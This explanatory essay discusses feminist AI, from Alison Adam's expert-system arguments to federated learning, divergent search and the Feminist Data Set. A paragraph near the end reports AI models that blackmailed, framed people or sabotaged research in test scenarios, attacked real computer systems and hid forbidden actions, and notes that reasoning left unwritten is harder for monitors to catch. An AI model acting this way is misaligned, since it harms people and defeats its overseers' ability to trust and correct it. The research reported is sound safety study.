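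The British media theorist Sarah Kember was as critical of Plant's determinism as Adam's principles would require, but she wanted feminists to work more closely with scientists. In 2002 she argued that feminists should engage with the new biology, including artificial life, through dialogue rather than oppose it. Adam had objected that the creatures of artificial life have bodies but no culture. A feminist who makes that objection from outside the field may influence other feminists, but working with the researchers would give her some chance of changing what they simulate. Adam had already accepted this reasoning for expert systems, since she supervised students who wrote them. Applying it to artificial life would mean finding researchers willing to treat culture as part of the problem from the start.

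## Can feminist values be built into an AI system?

Adam supervised expert systems after arguing that written rules leave out much of what people know. Her reasons for going ahead form an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Every AI system contains somebody's view of what is true and what matters.
2. Its builders could therefore have put in a different view, such as a feminist one.
3. But the tools they have turn knowledge into rules with no body behind them, and the finished system goes into institutions that are already unequal. A feminist system may reproduce both faults.
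4. No other tools exist yet, though, and nobody will find out what these can do without trying.

She concluded that feminists should build systems anyway, and should not expect too much of them.

### A different view and a defensible purpose

Cyc supports the claim that an AI system contains somebody's view, because its engineers had to decide which statements to enter as knowledge. The claim is weaker for a program that sorts a list of addresses, though one can still ask why somebody wants the list. It applies best to programs that depend on judgments about what is relevant, likely or normal.

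This does not mean that builders can put in any view they like. If Furnival had written a more generous version of the Sex Discrimination Act into her program, the law would have stayed the same, and a woman who relied on the program would have lost her case. But Furnival could choose how to present the law, and could leave the decision to the user. These were real choices, though smaller than replacing a masculine view of the world with a feminist one.

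Builders also need a reason for preferring the feminist view. Adam rejected the view that "anything goes", so she could not justify that preference just by pointing out that every system is partial. A builder has to argue that existing systems serve some people badly and that the new one would serve them better, and others can check both claims.

Adam cared about what a technology is for as well as how it is designed. Toupin retells an exchange at a workshop on gender and technology, where a man asked Adam how a fighter aircraft would look different if a feminist designed it. She replied that feminists do not design fighter aircraft. Toupin takes this as a political commitment that there are kinds of AI feminists should not make. Read that way, it is a good answer, because the man had assumed that the purpose was settled and only the styling was open to discussion. Taken literally, it is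 probably false, since some feminists presumably work in the arms industry and others would defend building weapons for a country under attack.

The rule is easy to apply to a weapon but harder elsewhere. Kerry Mackereth, a researcher whom Toupin quotes, says that feminist AI will never involve predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crimes. But a program that estimates the danger a woman faces from a violent partner also makes forecasts for the police, and feminists could reasonably disagree about whether to build it.

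### Rules, institutions and who judges the result

Toupin reports that Adam later saw that the two student programs repeated some of the faults she had criticised, particularly in their use of disembodied knowledge. How much this matters depends on the subject. A statute and reports of past cases are already texts, so an expert system loses relatively little by storing them. It loses more with Scott's subject, because people also repair conversations with glances, pauses and tone of voice, which a rule about sentences leaves out.

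Adam's worry about institutions applies to any kind of software. Her 2000 article discusses information systems researchers, including Rudy Hirschheim and Heinz Klein, who hoped that systems analysts could free users from oppressive uses of power. They drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and one aim of such work was an "ideal speech situation" in which every voice gets a hearing. But Adam pointed to research showing that people often ignore or interrupt women, and may think a woman has said too much at a meeting when she has said less than the men.

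An analyst who designs a system from what people say at such a meeting will mostly be using what the men said. The system then stores some people's knowledge and leaves out the rest, which makes the inequality more lasting than it was in conversation. Adam also disliked the idea of the designer as a liberator, rescuing users who might not have realised they needed rescuing. Her account is plausible, but she bases it on studies of conversation and gives no example of a well-meant system that made matters worse.

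Adam wanted more projects in which designers would study how women work and later ask the same women whether the system had helped, "in their own terms". This modest programme fitted her view that a complete feminist alternative was unrealistic for the time being.

Users can judge only some aspects of a system well. A woman who had tried the legal adviser could say whether she understood it and whether she felt pushed into a decision. She could not easily tell if it had left out the one case that would have won her claim, so a lawyer would also need to help evaluate it. The women might also disagree with one another, and Adam does not explain whose judgement should then count.

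### The master's tools

In 1979 Audre Lorde, the Black American poet and essayist, told a feminist conference that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". She was criticizing feminist academics who had made little room for Black women and lesbians. Adam recalled the line when she considered whether feminists could use AI. According to Toupin, Adam believed they could use it tactically, to put a few scratches in the wall, and added that no other tools existed yet and that nobody could know without trying.

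Lorde's line about the master's tools applies only loosely to software. She used "tools" to mean habits of exclusion, and people cannot end exclusion by practising it. The custom of interviewing only recognised experts is closer to such a habit than Prolog is, and Scott broke with that custom while keeping the interview technique.

Adam's claim that there were no other tools was only partly true. Other kinds of AI existed, including the connectionist nets that Plant admired, though a master's student in 1993 would have struggled to build a legal advice system with one. There were also feminist ways of working with users. Adam's 2000 article cites the FLORENCE project, whose researchers developed a system with nurses, and "study circles" that their organisers deliberately set up on feminist lines. A team could have combined either approach with an expert system.

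Adam was right that only trying would show what the tools could do, as long as trying includes putting them to use. A prototype on a student's computer shows only that somebody can write the program. Her argument also assumes that a failed attempt does little harm. This is reasonable for an advisory program in a library, which people can ignore, but not for a system that decides who gets a council flat.

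### Learning from data instead of rules

Most AI now uses machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in examples instead of following rules that somebody has typed in. A new version of Scott's program could learn from recordings, including their pauses and overlaps, and might pick up habits that no feminist would think to mention in an interview. This partly answers Adam's complaint about written rules.

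There is still the question of whose knowledge an AI system contains. Keyes and Creel point out that developers rely on large free collections such as Wikipedia, Flickr photographs and Common Crawl web pages, which reflect the people already well represented there. Adding the missing people does not always benefit them. When critics complained that facial recognition was biased, technology companies used the complaint to justify bringing more varied populations into their surveillance.

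Keyes and Creel also consider how a developer would rebuild Scott's program using conventional methods. The developer would gather a vast number of examples of women's speech, standardize them, store them in one place and train a single model on them. Women would be handing over their conversations to whoever owned the database. Keyes and Creel would be reluctant to call that feminist, however well the model interpreted women's speech.

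Privacy techniques help only a little. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a postal code, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. She also identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous health records. Engineers can make such details less precise before they release data, but the owner of the original database can still search it, lose it to a thief or open it to a government agency.

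Their remedy is multitask federated learning. In federated learning, the data stay on users' devices, and training happens either there or at a centre that receives only reduced and anonymised information. Somebody at the centre usually still decides what the model should learn, but the multitask version lets participants set their own learning goals and contribute to other people's.

Suppose an advice centre in Manchester wants a program that notices when a caller's request has gone unheard, and a group of Jewish New Yorkers wants one that distinguishes friendly overlapping speech from interruption. Each group trains a copy of a shared model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes in the model's numerical settings. The system combines the changes to the part that both groups need, such as the one that recognises when the speaker changes, while each group keeps a separate part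 for its own task. This avoids the difficulty Adam saw in Scott's model, because the New Yorkers do not have to accept Manchester's idea of a conversation that has gone wrong.

Keyes and Creel say that this is not a complete fix. It does not change how the data are produced or whom society regards as worth listening to. They did not build such a system, and several practical problems remain. Whoever writes and maintains the shared software will have a good deal of power over the groups. A group with no recordings, or no computer good enough to train on, cannot take part. The changes that participants send back can also reveal something about their data, so the system would still need privacy techniques.

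### A search engine with more than one view

Keyes and Creel also propose showing users several perspectives at once. In their example, taken from Rodrigo Ochigame's "divergent search", someone searches for scientific papers on climate change. Nine of the top ten results come from North America and Western Europe, and the other, ranked sixth, comes from Latin America.

Ochigame's method keeps the original ranking but adds a rule about regions. In Keyes and Creel's version, the top ten has two papers from each of five regions: Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, Asia, and North America with Western Europe. A Latin American paper moves from sixth place to first, and the paper previously ranked first drops to fifth. Only three of the original top ten remain. The search engine does not have to be retrained, because all the papers were already in its ranking.

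This makes the engine's choice visible, but the engine still uses the old standard of relevance to select the two African papers. If papers rank higher under that standard when American scientists cite them, the reader will get the African papers that Americans cite most. Somebody also had to choose the regions, and "Asia" groups Japan with Bangladesh. Keyes and Creel recognise the problem of the shared standard and suggest training a model on several definitions of relevance or using separate models with different data. One version picks at random among the models' answers, which preserves variety but may make each answer somewhat worse.

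Keyes and Creel do not recommend this everywhere. A doctor using a diagnostic program needs to see the most likely illness, but a reader looking into a political dispute is helped more by a second opinion and has to do some of the judging, much as the users of Furnival's program did. They add that people who work closely with an automated system often come to trust it less. They consider this healthy if people had trusted the system more than it deserved.

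### Feminist AI after Adam

Toupin finds six meanings of "feminist AI" in current use. Only some of them involve building anything.

| Feminist AI as | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A system and the data behind it | Caroline Sinders's Feminist Data Set |
| Design | Who takes part in designing AI | Community workshops run by feminist.ai, a group in Los Angeles |
| Policy | Programmes that bring women and poorer countries into AI | A research network with Canadian public funding |
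| Culture | The norms that produce biased systems | Face recognition that works far better for white men than for Black women |
| Discourse | How people talk about gender and AI | A University of Florida heading for books such as Adam's |
| Science | What "intelligence" means | The argument that feminists should do without the category |

Sinders, an artist and design researcher, began the Feminist Data Set in 2017 to build a chatbot that could discuss feminism and to examine every stage of the process. At workshops in places such as London galleries and bookshops, she invited feminists to contribute texts. After each workshop, if too many of the texts were by white cisgender women, she asked for work by others. She also designed a tool for people who label data, as an alternative to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where such work is badly paid. Her tool included a calculator that worked out a living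 wage for the job.

The chatbot was still unfinished when Toupin wrote about it. Sinders regards the slowness as part of the protest, which is reasonable for an artwork, but nobody could yet talk to the chatbot. Scale is also a problem because, as Keyes and Creel note, machine learning usually needs more data than a small group can easily gather. Sinders could start from a large model that a company had already trained, but then most of the chatbot's training data would not come from her workshops.

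Choosing whose values go into a system is a different problem from getting the system to acquire them. Furnival hardly faced the second problem, because a Prolog program applies whatever rule the programmer writes, whereas developers of a language model have to train it and then see how it behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and wrote a "constitution" of values for them to learn. The researchers put an older model into fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail people, frame them or sabotage research. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which the assistant advised people on their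 own dilemmas worked at least as well, and did better on a broader audit. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. All the tests covered a limited range of situations, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He also worries that such behaviour will become harder to catch by reading what models write, because more of their thinking happens without being put into words. None of this work concerned feminist values, but it suggests that Sinders would have to test her chatbot on conversations quite unlike the texts people had given her.

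Adam never had funding, but it has since become available. The Canadian network in Toupin's policy category received two million Canadian dollars for 2021 to 2024. Women at the Table, a Swiss organisation, started the network with university partners in Costa Rica and Thailand. By December 2022 the network had chosen several projects to develop into prototypes. The Via Libre Foundation in Argentina was working on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on which words appear near them. In these, "nurse" tends to be close to words for women, and "salary" and "leader" close to words for men. The foundation's tool was meant to reduce the discrimination that results.

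DataGénero, also in Argentina, was working with criminal court officials there and in Mexico on an open-source system to make the handling of gender-based violence cases more transparent. Furnival's adviser helped one person at a time to use the courts, whereas a public record of how judges treat such cases could help many people, including those who never use a computer. But the system depends on the cooperation of the courts whose conduct it is supposed to expose, which is the same problem with institutions that Adam raised. Toupin describes the purpose of these projects but reports no results from their use. She also asks whether funding draws feminist organisations towards AI when something else might do more about violence.

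### The charge of mere inclusion

Toupin concludes that feminist AI has not yet moved beyond inclusion. Its makers bring in new people and new data but do little to challenge the economic system in which both exist. She includes Adam's prototypes in this criticism. In its summary, the Canadian site Parité Sciences stresses her doubt that AI can be fully feminist while its development relies on extraction, capitalism and discrimination.

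Toupin draws here on Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, who argued in 2019 that there is no such thing as feminist AI. They agreed with Adam that the field had been rationalist and masculine from the start, but disagreed that feminists should try to use it. In their view, widening the category of intelligence to admit more people leaves the category and its associated ideas of ownership and use intact. Their main example was Luna, a hologram of a woman with blue eyes and long dark hair that a humanitarian organisation designed to teach and give medical advice. Its answers came from sources such as Wikipedia. But Luna's makers did not describe it as feminist AI, so it is weak evidence against people who describe their own systems that way.

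The charge fits some projects better than others. Christine Meinders, who founded feminist.ai to open up AI design to people with little or no coding experience, also registered "Feminist AI" as an American trademark, which turned a phrase that anyone could use into property. Sinders's wage calculator, however, is about what workers earn, and Keyes and Creel's proposal is about who holds the data. Neither would change who owns the mines and the data centres. No single program could, and Furnival's adviser would have failed by that standard even if every case it advised on had been won.

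Like Adam, Toupin thinks that feminist AI can be a tactical intervention and a form of resistance to large discriminatory systems. But Atanasoski and Vora would have feminists put their effort elsewhere, and a women's organisation with one paid worker might well agree with them. It would need to know whether a program would help its clients more than a second adviser would, which depends on the program and on how many people are waiting to see its current adviser.
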